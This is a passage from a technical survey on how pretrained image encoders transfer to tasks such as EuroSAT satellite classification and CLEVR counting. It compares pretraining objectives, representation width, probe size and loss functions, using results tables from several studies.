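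In the main version, each task has 1,000 labelled images, 800 for training and 200 for choosing settings. Zhai and colleagues compared 18 methods: training from scratch and 17 kinds of ImageNet pretraining. Seven of the 17 were generative, four were self-supervised, and six used some or all of ImageNet's labels. Almost all the encoders were ResNet-50s, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the pretraining objective. The researchers fine-tuned every encoder with a small search over learning rates and training lengths, and reported the median of three runs.

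The table averages their per-task results within each group, for 1,000 labels. "Rotation" again means self-supervised rotation prediction.

| Method | Natural | Specialised | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 26.9% | 65.8% | 43.6% |
| Rotation, fine-tuned | 53.3% | 78.6% | 55.5% |
| ImageNet labels, fine-tuned | 72.6% | 82.2% | 51.1% |
| Labels and rotation, fine-tuned | 73.1% | 83.3% | 54.8% |
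| ImageNet labels, frozen | 66.2% | 77.8% | 38.6% |

Fine-tuned supervised encoders beat models trained from scratch by about 46 points on natural tasks, 16 on specialised tasks and 7.5 on structured tasks. Much of the gain on structured tasks comes from KITTI, where pretraining raised accuracy from 36.9% to 75.3%. The average gain across the other seven structured tasks was only about 3 points.

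Rotation pretraining trailed supervised pretraining by 19 points on natural tasks but led by more than 4 points on structured ones. Zhai and colleagues conclude that supervised encoders become invariant to features that structured tasks require, and that self-supervised encoders keep some of those features. This fits the prediction that a training objective can discard information about number and distance, and it is fairly good evidence because both kinds of encoder were pretrained on the same images. Training on labels and rotation together did well in all three task groups, so an encoder doesn't have to give up object recognition to improve on structured tasks.

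Self-supervision could also replace many of the labels. An encoder trained on a tenth of ImageNet's labels averaged 61.6% over the 19 tasks, and adding a rotation task on all the images raised this to 64.8%, close to the 65.6% achieved with every label. Generative pretraining did much worse. Encoders from autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, averaged 32% to 38%, below the 42.1% for no pretraining. One generative method, BigBiGAN, was an exception, averaging 59.1%.

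### EuroSAT and CLEVR in VTAB

The group averages hide a large difference between the two CLEVR tasks. The next table shows results for supervised ImageNet pretraining on EuroSAT and CLEVR, with 1,000 labels and with the full training sets (21,600 images for EuroSAT and 70,000 for CLEVR). The last column is $G_{\text{scratch}}$, which is positive when training from scratch beat the frozen encoder.

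| Task | Labels | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Frozen | $G_{\text{scratch}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 1,000 | 84.8% | 95.3% | 91.8% | −7.0 |
| EuroSAT | all | 96.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | −0.3 |
| CLEVR counting | 1,000 | 38.5% | 41.8% | 40.7% | −2.2 |
| CLEVR counting | all | 99.7% | 99.8% | 61.7% | +38.0 |
| CLEVR distance | 1,000 | 54.8% | 52.5% | 38.2% | +16.6 |
| CLEVR distance | all | 89.4% | 92.1% | 55.1% | +34.3 |

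On EuroSAT, the frozen ImageNet encoder helped when labels were scarce and otherwise performed about as well as a network trained from scratch. It did far worse on CLEVR. Even with 70,000 labelled scenes, a linear probe miscounted the objects in 38% of test images, while the same architecture trained from scratch made almost no mistakes. More labels can't fix this, but a nonlinear probe might.

Distance was the only one of the three tasks on which fine-tuning the supervised encoder did worse than starting from random weights, and this happened only with 1,000 labels, by 2.3 points. Frozen autoencoders did poorly overall but well on distance, where the best reached 52.9% with 1,000 labels, nearly 15 points above the supervised encoder. An autoencoder has to encode where things are to reconstruct an image, so this also suggests that the difference comes from the training objective.

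The fine-tuned results with few labels depend heavily on tuning. Zhai and colleagues repeated some experiments with 100 random combinations of settings per task, including longer training and larger images. On counting with 1,000 labels, the network trained from scratch rose from 38.5% to 66.0%, the supervised one from 41.8% to 78.8%, and the encoder pretrained on labels and rotation from 48.2% to 96.2%. The original, shorter search had therefore understated how much ImageNet pretraining helps with counting. Results on the distance task changed much less, and training from scratch still led the supervised encoder by 59.2% to 58.3%. On EuroSAT, pretraining kept a lead of 4.3 points with 1,000 labels, but both networks reached 98.8% with all the labels.

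Freezing the supervised encoder lowered its average over all 19 tasks from 65.6% to about 57%. Accuracy fell by about 4 points on specialised tasks, 6 on natural tasks and 12 on structured tasks, where the frozen encoder scored 5 points below training from scratch. Freezing also changed the ranking of methods. The encoder from a class-conditional BigGAN, an image generator, beat two self-supervised methods based on image patches when all three were frozen, but trailed them by about 15 points after fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues therefore call linear evaluation, which keeps the encoder frozen, a poor substitute for fine-tuning. That is fair for their purpose, but the frozen results are more relevant to anyone who plans to keep the encoder frozen, and they are bad on CLEVR.

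### Images collected for a purpose

VTAB shows that ImageNet pretraining helps on EuroSAT when labels are limited. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* by Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tests whether models with higher ImageNet accuracy help more. They noticed that all 12 datasets in the earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues came from the web, often through the same image searches that supplied ImageNet. So they fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets collected for practical purposes.

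The table shows how scores on the new task relate to ImageNet scores for the networks above 70% on ImageNet. A slope of 0.10 means that ten extra points on ImageNet go with one extra point on the new task.

| Dataset | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Retinal photographs (eye disease) | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins under the microscope | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Skin lesions (melanoma) | 0.44 | 0.05 |
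| Diseased cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | 0.05 | 0.00 |

These correlations are far below 0.96, partly because each is for a single dataset, while the earlier figure was for an average of 12. The two studies cover a similar range of ImageNet accuracies, so a narrower range can't explain the difference. Fang and colleagues also reproduced the strong correlation on CIFAR-10, a web-sourced dataset with ten classes, in their own set-up, so the number of classes is an unlikely cause.

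A flat line can mean that better ImageNet features don't help with a task, or that the task has no room left for improvement. To distinguish between these, Fang and colleagues used four of the datasets from public competitions, where the winning entries show what is achievable. On the retinal photographs, their improved ResNet-50 scored 0.896 on the competition's agreement measure, and the winning entry scored 0.936. So there was room to improve, and extra training data and stronger augmentation helped, but better ImageNet architectures didn't.

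The second explanation is much more likely for EuroSAT, since fine-tuned networks already score close to the maximum on it. EuroSAT's near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether ImageNet features suit satellite images.

Fang and colleagues suspect that the source of the images matters. A large enough model trained on web photographs can learn the distribution that other web datasets come from, but its training data may include nothing like a retinal scan. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, their six datasets were farther from ImageNet than the earlier 12. But distance doesn't fully explain the results. Protein microscopy looks nothing like ImageNet and gained the most from better models, while cassava leaves, which are ordinary photographs of plants, gained almost nothing.

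*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) found a similar pattern with frozen encoders. Across 46 of them, ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in average scores on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton and recognising animal behaviour from drones. The rank correlation was 0.55 overall and 0.42 among encoders above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens takes this to mean that ImageNet accuracy is less predictive among the strongest encoders, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for a modest overall correlation. The confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.45 to 0.64 for all the encoders, 0.15 to 0.65 for the stronger ones), and any correlation tends to shrink when the weaker models are left out.

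### Larger and newer surveys

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison beyond ImageNet encoders. It reported more than 1,500 training runs on public models, including CLIP, masked autoencoders and encoders trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet. Tasks included classification, object detection, segmentation (labelling each pixel) and image retrieval, and EuroSAT was one of six classification datasets. ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels, performed best overall.

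Goldblum and colleagues found that results on different kinds of task usually had rank correlations above 0.8, and they took this as support for general-purpose encoders. VTAB suggests there is less support for them, and the choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Goldblum and colleagues did include detection and segmentation, which need positions, but for these they trained another network on top of the encoder, and none of their tasks required predicting a count or a depth from a single frozen vector. One hint in the other direction is that MiDaS, a model pretrained to estimate depth, was competitive on classification, even for satellite images.

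They scored each encoder on each dataset by subtracting the mean accuracy of all the encoders and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts datasets on a common scale, but it also makes small differences on an easy dataset like EuroSAT count as much as large differences on other datasets.

EuroSAT is also easy for large frozen encoders. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports linear probes of 15 vision transformers on 18 datasets. The table compares four of these transformers, each with 307 million parameters, using the average of the final layer's patch vectors. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are successors to DINO, and AIMv2 learns to predict an image piece by piece. Infograph contains infographic-style pictures of everyday objects.

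| Encoder | EuroSAT | Infograph | Average of 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 96.5% | 23.9% | 66.0% |
| DINOv2 | 97.4% | 44.3% | 78.0% |
| DINOv3 | 97.5% | 49.9% | 79.8% |
| AIMv2 | 97.7% | 56.4% | 79.4% |

The newer encoders beat the supervised one by 12 to 14 points on average but by barely a point on EuroSAT. The supervised transformer's 96.5% equals the frozen ResNet-50's score in VTAB seven years earlier. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two studies prepared their data differently, but the EuroSAT score has changed very little despite years of progress on general encoders. When all the labels are available, EuroSAT accuracy no longer distinguishes good frozen encoders from excellent ones.

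CLEVR's counting and distance tasks remain hard for recent encoders. Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, ran linear probes on all 19 VTAB tasks. Their method, Bootleg, hides parts of an image and trains the encoder to predict what several layers of a teacher network compute for the missing parts. A Bootleg encoder pretrained on ImageNet scored 49.5% on CLEVR counting and 48.0% on distance. A smaller model distilled from DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, scored 49.4% and 48.8%. Both got about half the counting answers wrong, although people find the task trivial. The much larger dataset evidently didn't solve the problem, but the encoders also differ in training objective, so the near tie doesn't prove that more images are useless for counting.

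*MIEB*, by Xiao, Chung and colleagues (2025), covers the widest range of tasks, with 50 models tested on 130 of them, and no kind of model led in every category. Among the 20 models with the best overall scores, a large CLIP-style encoder scored highest in linear probing (86.0%) but lowest on visual questions about things like counting and spatial relations (39.4%). VLM2Vec, which is built on a language model that accepts images, scored highest on those questions (62.1%) and tied for lowest in linear probing (62.0%). For the questions, Xiao and colleagues simply added the CLIP-style models' text and image vectors, whereas VLM2Vec processes the text and image together. This put the CLIP-style models at a disadvantage, so the reversal can't show that CLIP's image representation lacks information about counts.

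### Models that differ in several ways at once

Surveys of public models are useful for choosing an encoder but give little evidence of why it works. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that an exact like-for-like comparison was infeasible because the available models differed in data, architecture and amount of tuning. Supervised encoders topped their rankings, but many of them had been trained on ImageNet-21k, so the ranking alone doesn't show that labels are the best objective. Among models with similar amounts of pretraining data, self-supervised and image-text methods did better on classification and retrieval, while supervised ones kept their lead in detection and segmentation.

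Differences in architecture can be misleading in the same way. Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained Inception v4 on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, and beat the best published result for a single network pretrained on Places, which is much closer to SUN397 in content. The newer architecture may have outweighed a real benefit from the better-matched images. This explanation is at least as likely as the alternative, that matching the domain doesn't matter.

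Giving every encoder the same test procedure doesn't separate the effects of data, objective, size and training recipe. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) makes this point about small networks, and treats each architecture and its downloaded weights as a single "model package" whose parts the comparison can't separate. Statistical adjustment doesn't help much either, because 16 or 19 models, many from the same few families, provide too few independent cases to estimate each effect separately.

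Comparisons of satellite encoders have the same problem, and the encoders also differ in sensors and resolution. *How do Self-Supervised Remote Sensing Vision Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that these differences make the effect of the pretraining objective hard to isolate. However, three of its encoders shared a pretraining dataset and an architecture, and their results still varied considerably from task to task. This smaller comparison is better evidence than the full ranking that the objective matters.

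VTAB is the most controlled of the large surveys, so its main result, that supervised features are weak on structured tasks, is the easiest to interpret. But because all its pretrained encoders learned from ImageNet photographs, it cannot show whether other photographs would have produced better features for CLEVR or EuroSAT. Kotar and colleagues varied the photographs and also found that ImageNet accuracy correlated weakly or even negatively with results on structural tasks.

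## Experiments that widen the final representation

Almost all the encoders in VTAB were ResNet-50s, which normally output 2,048 values, so that survey can't show whether an output of this size is too small. Bordes and colleagues tested this by changing the number of feature maps in the last block of a ResNet-50, just before the averaging step, while keeping the earlier blocks the same. They tried ten values of $D$, from 512 to 32,768. They trained a network of each width on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data, either with labels or with SimCLR, VICReg or BYOL, then fitted linear probes to the frozen encoders.

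Part of their motivation was that self-supervised researchers had reused encoders from supervised work, where a 2,048-value representation happened to suit the task. Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer had already complained in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) that researchers paid far more attention to the pretraining task than to the choice of network.

### Encoders trained with labels

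The table shows linear-probe accuracy for the supervised encoders at four of the ten widths.

| Test | $D$ = 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all labels | 76.24% | 75.47% | 75.03% | 74.69% |
| ImageNet, 10% of labels | 73.12% | 71.36% | 69.27% | 67.99% |
| ImageNet, 1% of labels | 56.38% | 54.06% | 50.24% | 47.88% |
| Places205 | 47.98% | 51.90% | 54.30% | 55.65% |
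| CIFAR-100 | 52.94% | 62.03% | 67.93% | 72.62% |
| EuroSAT | 84.46% | 88.82% | 93.64% | 95.92% |
| CLEVR counting | 40.09% | 48.37% | 51.88% | 55.32% |
| CLEVR distance | 41.74% | 46.37% | 51.97% | 54.38% |

Widening the final representation lowers accuracy on ImageNet but raises it on every other dataset tested. On EuroSAT, the error rate falls from 15.54% with the narrowest encoder to 4.08% with the widest, a 74% reduction. The widest encoder's error rate is also 64% lower than that of an encoder with the usual 2,048 values.

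The CLEVR gains are similar to the satellite gains in percentage points but much smaller as a share of the errors. Widening the representation from 512 to 32,768 values removes 22% of the errors on distance and 25% on counting, and even the widest encoder gets about 45% of the test scenes wrong on each task. Width therefore looks like a strong remedy for satellite images but a weak one for rendered scenes.

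Bordes and colleagues attribute the opposite trends to how well the pretraining and downstream tasks match. A small output encourages strong invariances, which help on the pretraining task but can hurt on a different one.

The wide encoder's deficit on ImageNet also depends on the number of labels. It is 1.6 points with all of them, 5.1 with a tenth and 8.5 with a hundredth. The encoder apparently still holds most of the information needed to distinguish ImageNet's classes, but a probe needs more examples to extract it.

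### Self-supervised encoders

The self-supervised encoders improved on ImageNet as well. Each cell gives accuracy at 512 values and then at 32,768.

| Pretraining | ImageNet | EuroSAT | CLEVR counting | CLEVR distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 76.24 → 74.69% | 84.46 → 95.92% | 40.09 → 55.32% | 41.74 → 54.38% |
| SimCLR | 61.85 → 71.08% | 87.26 → 91.68% | 44.78 → 51.09% | 43.43 → 53.72% |
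| VICReg | 63.81 → 72.21% | 86.14 → 93.16% | 42.35 → 52.07% | 42.12 → 52.75% |
| BYOL | 57.82 → 68.07% | 78.74 → 88.28% | 35.73 → 44.51% | 36.41 → 47.93% |

This fits the same explanation. Classifying objects is a new task for an encoder trained to match views of the same image, so ImageNet behaves like any other transfer test.

Width also changes which objective performs best. At 512 values, SimCLR beats supervised training on EuroSAT and both CLEVR tasks, but at 32,768, supervised training beats every other method on all three. Comparing objectives at only one width could therefore suggest that training with labels hurts counting or that it helps, depending on the width.

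The published figures have no error bars, and small differences are probably noise. For example, SimCLR's EuroSAT accuracy fell from 88.58% to 88.20% as $D$ grew from 1,024 to 4,096. The main gains are far larger than this drop.

### Why extra width might protect information

Bordes and colleagues offer an explanation for the simplest case, where the projector is a single matrix. Let $h = f(x)$ be the representation, with $D$ values, and let the projector be a matrix $W$ with $K$ rows and $D$ columns. The loss sees only $z = Wh$. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the encoder is

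$$\nabla_h L = W^\top \nabla_z L.$$

Every such gradient is a weighted sum of the $K$ rows of $W$, so all of them lie in a subspace of at most $\min(D, K)$ dimensions. If $D$ is much larger than $K$, most directions in the representation receive no direct signal from the loss.

To see what happens to those directions, suppose that the encoder is also linear, so $h = Vx$. Let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace spanned by the rows of $W$, and split $V$ into two parts:

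$$V = V_1 + V_2, \qquad V_1 = PV, \qquad V_2 = (I - P)V.$$

Since $WV_2 = 0$, the loss doesn't depend on $V_2$. If $W$ stays frozen during training, gradient descent changes $V_1$ and leaves $V_2$ at its random initial values. The part of the representation that comes from $V_2$ is then a random mixture of the pixels. It isn't tuned to any task, but training hasn't made it insensitive to colour or position either, so a probe may be able to recover them.

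With $D$ = 32,768 and $K$ = 32, the objective can shape only 32 of the 32,768 directions, or about 0.1%. With $K$ = 16,384 it can shape half. The smaller projector should therefore preserve more, and in one experiment it did. Bordes and colleagues trained SimCLR encoders with 32,768 output values and a linear projector on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet was 67.4% with $K$ = 32 and 65.3% with $K$ = 16,384. On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of 8,142 species with very uneven class sizes, it was 27.8% and 23.9%. Removing the projector reduced accuracy to 46.7% on ImageNet and 4.1% on iNaturalist.

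### Where the explanation falls short

The derivation holds exactly only for a linear encoder and a frozen projector. In real training $W$ also changes, so the protected directions move. A ResNet's earlier layers also feed all $D$ outputs, so a gradient arriving through 32 directions still alters the inputs to the other 32,736. Those directions would then retain a random mixture of trained features rather than raw pixels.

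The experiments further limit the explanation. On CIFAR-10, with ordinary training batches, changing $K$ made no difference for a given $D$. A small $K$ helped only when each batch contained two classes. With a nonlinear projector, which most methods use, the ratio $D/K$ had no effect even for those unbalanced batches, although a larger $D$ still improved accuracy.

Results from ImageNet also suggest that the unshaped directions are not responsible for the benefit. The first layer of a nonlinear projector is a matrix too, so the limit on the gradient still applies, with $K$ as the size of that layer. If the unshaped directions were responsible, a first layer of 32 units should beat one of 8,192. For a SimCLR encoder with 32,768 values and a three-layer projector, the smaller first layer gave 68.9% and the larger one 71.1%.

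The supervised encoders provide another check, because their final classifier is a linear map with $K$ = 1,000, one output per class. The loss shapes every direction at $D$ = 512 and all but about two dozen at $D$ = 1,024. Yet doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 raised CLEVR counting from 40.09% to 45.79%, the largest gain from any doubling, and added 2.7 points on EuroSAT. Unshaped directions can't explain these gains, though they may contribute to those at larger widths.

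A different account comes from Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* They analyse an idealised version of view matching in which the encoder has $r$ uncorrelated outputs of equal variance. They prove that the best such encoder keeps the $r$ features of an image that change least from one view to another. For a task with two classes, the amount of useful signal that it captures is

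$$B_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \beta_j^2,$$

where $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the task depends on the $j$-th most stable feature. Adding outputs can only increase $B_r$. Their example is a set of face photographs with altered colours, where an encoder might keep the smile but lose the hair colour.

Random cropping can change the number of objects in a scene but leaves it partly predictable, so features related to counting could rank fairly low and enter the representation only when $r$ is large. This would explain the gains for SimCLR and VICReg without assuming that training leaves some directions untouched. But the theory applies the objective to the representation itself, while in practice it is applied to the projector's output. The theory also doesn't cover supervised training, where the transfer gains were largest.

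Having more outputs also doesn't guarantee that more of them will be useful. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) measured the effective rank of a small vision transformer's representation, which is a measure of how many directions the representation uses. High effective rank was necessary but not sufficient for good linear-probe accuracy.

### The number of labels

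Wide representations could be a poor choice when labels are scarce. Luthra and colleagues bound the error of a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class average, given $m$ labelled examples per class. Leaving out smaller terms, the bound is

$$\text{error} \lesssim 1 - B_r + \frac{r}{m}.$$

The bound shows where the trade-off comes from, since widening shrinks $1 - B_r$ but increases $r/m$. However, it is too loose to use for choosing a width for EuroSAT. With about 2,000 labelled images per class, $r/m$ is about 1 for 2,048 outputs and 16 for 32,768, and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

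Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) solve a simpler model exactly in *Optimal Representation Size*. In this model, pretraining finds the directions along which unlabelled data vary most and keeps a fraction of them. A linear regression then learns the task from the directions that were kept. Keeping very few directions works best when unlabelled data are plentiful, labels are few, and the task depends on the directions of greatest variation. Keeping nearly all of them is better when there are many labels or the task depends on other directions.

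This matches the supervised results quite well. The narrowest encoder did best on ImageNet with 1% of the labels, which is a well-aligned task with few examples, and the widest did best on CLEVR, which is poorly aligned. Njaradi and colleagues checked the theory on autoencoders trained with representations of different sizes, and on language models, where they kept only part of a finished representation. They didn't test image encoders.

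Widening helped the self-supervised encoders even with 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 images per class. SimCLR rose from 28.85% to 35.30% and BYOL from 21.63% to 33.58%, so the extra weights in the probe evidently don't always hurt when labels are few. Widening may instead have hurt the supervised encoder because its narrow version groups the ImageNet classes so tightly that a few examples are enough. Bordes and colleagues didn't vary the number of labels on EuroSAT or CLEVR, so it's unclear whether a wide encoder would help with only 1,000 labelled satellite images.

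### Backgrounds, rare classes and sparse outputs

If a wider encoder keeps more information, some of it will be misleading. Bordes and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet pictures grouped into nine broad classes, with edited backgrounds. The table shows accuracy for the supervised encoders.

| Background | $D$ = 512 | 2,048 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.5% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
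| Removed, leaving only the foreground | 78.2% | 74.2% | 70.0% |
| Taken from a picture of the same class | 78.0% | 75.8% | 71.7% |
| Taken from a picture of a random class | 70.7% | 66.8% | 62.5% |

Removing the background lowers the narrow encoder's score by 14.3 points and the widest encoder's by 20. Using a background from the wrong class instead of the right one lowers their scores by 7.3 and 9.2 points. So the widest encoder relies more on an object's surroundings, which is a disadvantage here but could easily be useful on Places or EuroSAT, where the labels name the surroundings.

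The trade-off between the pretraining task and other tasks also appeared outside ImageNet. When Bordes and colleagues trained and tested on iNaturalist 2018, widening the representation from 512 to 32,768 values lowered supervised accuracy from 55.25% to 47.64%, but raised SimCLR's accuracy from 21.20% to 35.03% and VICReg's from 21.95% to 31.92%.

Methods like SimCLR are known to handle uneven classes poorly, because they tend to spread images out as if they belonged to groups of equal size. Bordes and colleagues exaggerated the problem by filling each training batch with images from only eight ImageNet classes. Compared with normal batches, this lowered SimCLR's score by 14.1 points when the encoder's output had 512 values and by 7.5 points when it had 32,768. With the same increase in output size, VICReg's drop shrank from 17.3 points to 9.8, and the supervised encoder's from 6.5 to 0.5.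 Here too, a larger output made the encoder less sensitive to a mismatch between the objective and the data.

The images regenerated from the representations are consistent with these results. The dogs generated from SimCLR's widest representation had similar colours and kept the pose and shadow, which had varied when the representation had 512 values. A NASA photograph of the Earth, which is unlike anything in ImageNet, was also regenerated more faithfully from the wider encoder. The supervised encoder showed the same trend.

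Wide representations were also sparse. In a VICReg encoder with 32,768 outputs, at least half the values were zero for about 80% of ImageNet's validation images, while the version with 512 outputs had very few zeros. Bordes and colleagues replaced every non-zero value with a one, which clearly hurt a SimCLR encoder with 2,048 values but barely affected one with 32,768. At one bit per value, the wide representation takes 4,096 bytes per image, half as much as 2,048 ordinary 32-bit numbers, so storage is a weak objection to using it.

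### How much of the gain comes from the probe

A probe on 32,768 values has 64 times as many weights as one on 512, so some of the improvement might come from the larger probe. Extra weights don't always help, since the supervised encoder did worse on ImageNet with the same larger probe. But the encoder's narrow version already separated the ImageNet classes well, so that result only partly rules out probe size as an explanation.

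In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) explain why a linear probe in particular benefits from more dimensions. Suppose an encoder maps cats, dogs, oranges and lemons to the four corners of a square. A straight line can separate any one corner from the others, but not two opposite corners from the other two. In three dimensions, the four points can form a pyramid, and a flat plane can separate any subset of them from the rest. In general, if the augmentations divide images into $n$ groups whose members should count as equivalent, a linear probe can solve every task defined on those groups only if the representation has at least $n - 1$ dimensions. More flexible probes need fewer dimensions.

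They tested this on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with a variant of SimCLR. They widened the output of a ResNet-18 from 512 to 2,048 values and used low-rank layers around it to keep the number of encoder parameters comparable. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.6%. The gains from width were smaller when the probe was a network with two hidden layers. Bordes and colleagues similarly found on ImageNet that the advantage of a nonlinear probe over a linear one shrank as SimCLR's representation grew. Part of the benefit of width therefore comes from making information easier to read out rather than from retaining more of it in the encoder.

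The theorem is less relevant to CLEVR counting, because it covers only tasks whose labels survive the augmentations.

A more serious concern is that the standard-width baseline may be too weak. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) also probed a frozen supervised ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its ImageNet accuracy was 75.58%, almost the same as the 75.47% of Bordes and colleagues' version. The table's last column gives Zhang and Bottou's CIFAR results and, for the other three tasks, Zhai and colleagues' results with all the labels.

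| Test | Bordes and colleagues, 2,048 values | Bordes and colleagues, 32,768 values | Another study, 2,048 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.84% | 89.38% | 90.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.03% | 72.62% | 73.23% |
| EuroSAT | 88.82% | 95.92% | 96.5% |
| CLEVR counting | 48.37% | 55.32% | 61.7% |
| CLEVR distance | 46.37% | 54.38% | 55.1% |

In all five cases, an ordinary ResNet-50 in another study beat the widest encoder here. This suggests that better training or a better probe can recover as much performance as a sixteenfold increase in width does. The studies used different training recipes and test procedures, so the comparison doesn't prove that width is useless.

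The probe's settings are one possible cause. Bordes and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every $D$. Their optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. With 1,024 images per batch, 100 passes through a training set the size of EuroSAT's take about 2,000 steps, so a weight can move by only about 0.2 in total. A probe with many more weights can change its scores further in the same number of steps, so the narrow probes may not have finished training. The supervised encoder's results with 1% of ImageNet's labels count against this explanation, because the narrowest version performed best there after even fewer steps. Choosing the learning rate separately for each width would show whether the explanation is correct.

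### Wider networks and several networks

Widening a whole network seems to help supervised transfer less than widening its last block. Zhang and Bottou compared several ways of reaching 8,192 output values, with all encoders trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Encoder | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 (2,048 values) | 23.5 million | 75.58% | 37.91% | 73.23% |
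| One network, four times as wide throughout | 375 million | 78.46% | 38.71% | 74.81% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 million | 75.62% | 41.89% | 74.06% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately, outputs joined | 94 million | 78.15% | 46.55% | 78.19% |

The last three encoders need probes of the same size, yet their gains on iNaturalist range from 0.8 to 8.6 points, so the number of probe weights can't explain the difference. Zhang and Bottou attribute it to how training selects features. Once a network can do its training task, a feature that adds nothing further tends to disappear, even if it would help on other tasks. Networks that start from different random weights happen to keep different features, so joining the networks preserves more variety.

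They found the same trade-off without changing width. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, scored 94.89% on that dataset but 29.17% when probed on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, the scores were 91.41% and 49.68%. So a small output is only one reason a network drops features. A practitioner who can't retrain an encoder at a larger width may do better by joining the outputs of several existing encoders.

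For self-supervised pretraining, the evidence on whole-network width is more mixed. With VICReg, Bordes and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with a wider output beat much deeper and wider ResNets on ImageNet, whereas supervised training benefited more from depth and overall width. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) found that widening small convolutional networks throughout improved their self-supervised accuracy, but it tested them only on the datasets they were trained on. Zhang and Bottou again got better transfer from joining separate self-supervised networks than from a single wide one. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) examines the hypothesis that spare capacity can hinder transfer to other data, because the later layers of a network with more parameters than its training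 task needs compress the representation.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, had already found a benefit from width on a much smaller scale. They trained networks to tell how far a handwritten digit had been shifted sideways, then froze them and fitted a new linear layer to identify the digit. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 2,000 units to 20 layers of 250, with roughly equal numbers of parameters. All did about equally well on the shifts, but the wide ones identified the digits much better. Since the narrow networks were also deeper, the difference could be due to width, depth or both.

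Bordes and colleagues left vision transformers for later work because the width of a transformer's output is tied to the width of every layer. In *Thicker and Quicker*, Fuller, Yassin and colleagues (2025) avoid this constraint by replacing the class token with a "Jumbo" token several times wider than the patch vectors. Before each attention step, the model splits this token into pieces of the same width as the patch vectors. After the step, it rejoins the pieces and processes them together.

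With masked-autoencoder pretraining, the Jumbo token raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 68.1% to 73.0% for ViT-Base and from 73.0% to 74.0% for ViT-Large. It also increased ViT-Base's parameter count from 87 million to 131 million. In a supervised test on ImageNet-21k, the Jumbo model scored 47.0%, while a ViT-Base with wider vectors for every token and slightly more parameters scored 47.1%. The main advantage of widening only the global token was speed.

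One result conflicts with the ResNet findings. Fuller and colleagues tested a small transformer with the wide token but without the extra layer that processes it. It scored 43.6% on ImageNet-21k, against 41.5% for a standard design, and differed mainly in that its classifier received 2,304 values instead of 384. So widening improved supervised accuracy on the pretraining task, perhaps because 384 values are very few for 10,450 classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since the narrowest ResNet did best on iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species.

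No published study seems to have repeated the full range of widths on EuroSAT or CLEVR with vision transformers. Widening may add little on EuroSAT, because the large transformers that Odonnat and colleagues probed already scored between 96.5% and 97.7% with vectors of only 1,024 values, higher than the ResNet with 32,768.

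## Experiments that change the training objective

Changing the loss function may preserve features that the pretraining task doesn't need, as a wider output can, but without adding outputs. To isolate the loss function's effect, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on the same ImageNet photographs and labels with nine objectives in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020). They trained eight networks per objective, each from different random weights, and tuned each objective's settings on held-out ImageNet images.

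### Nine objectives on the same photographs

All nine objectives act on the class scores $z = Wf(x) + b$ or on what produces them:

- Softmax cross-entropy is the standard loss, described earlier for the linear probe.
- Label smoothing and dropout were among the four training choices that together lowered frozen transfer accuracy in the earlier study of 16 networks. Here dropout acts on the representation.
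- An extra weight penalty adds $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ for the final layer only.
- A logit penalty adds $\beta\lVert z\rVert^2$, which keeps the scores small.
- Logit normalisation rescales the vector of scores to a fixed length.
- Cosine softmax scores each class by the angle between $f(x)$ and that class's weights, divided by a temperature $\tau$.
- Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.
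- Squared error pushes the correct score towards a fixed target and the others towards zero.

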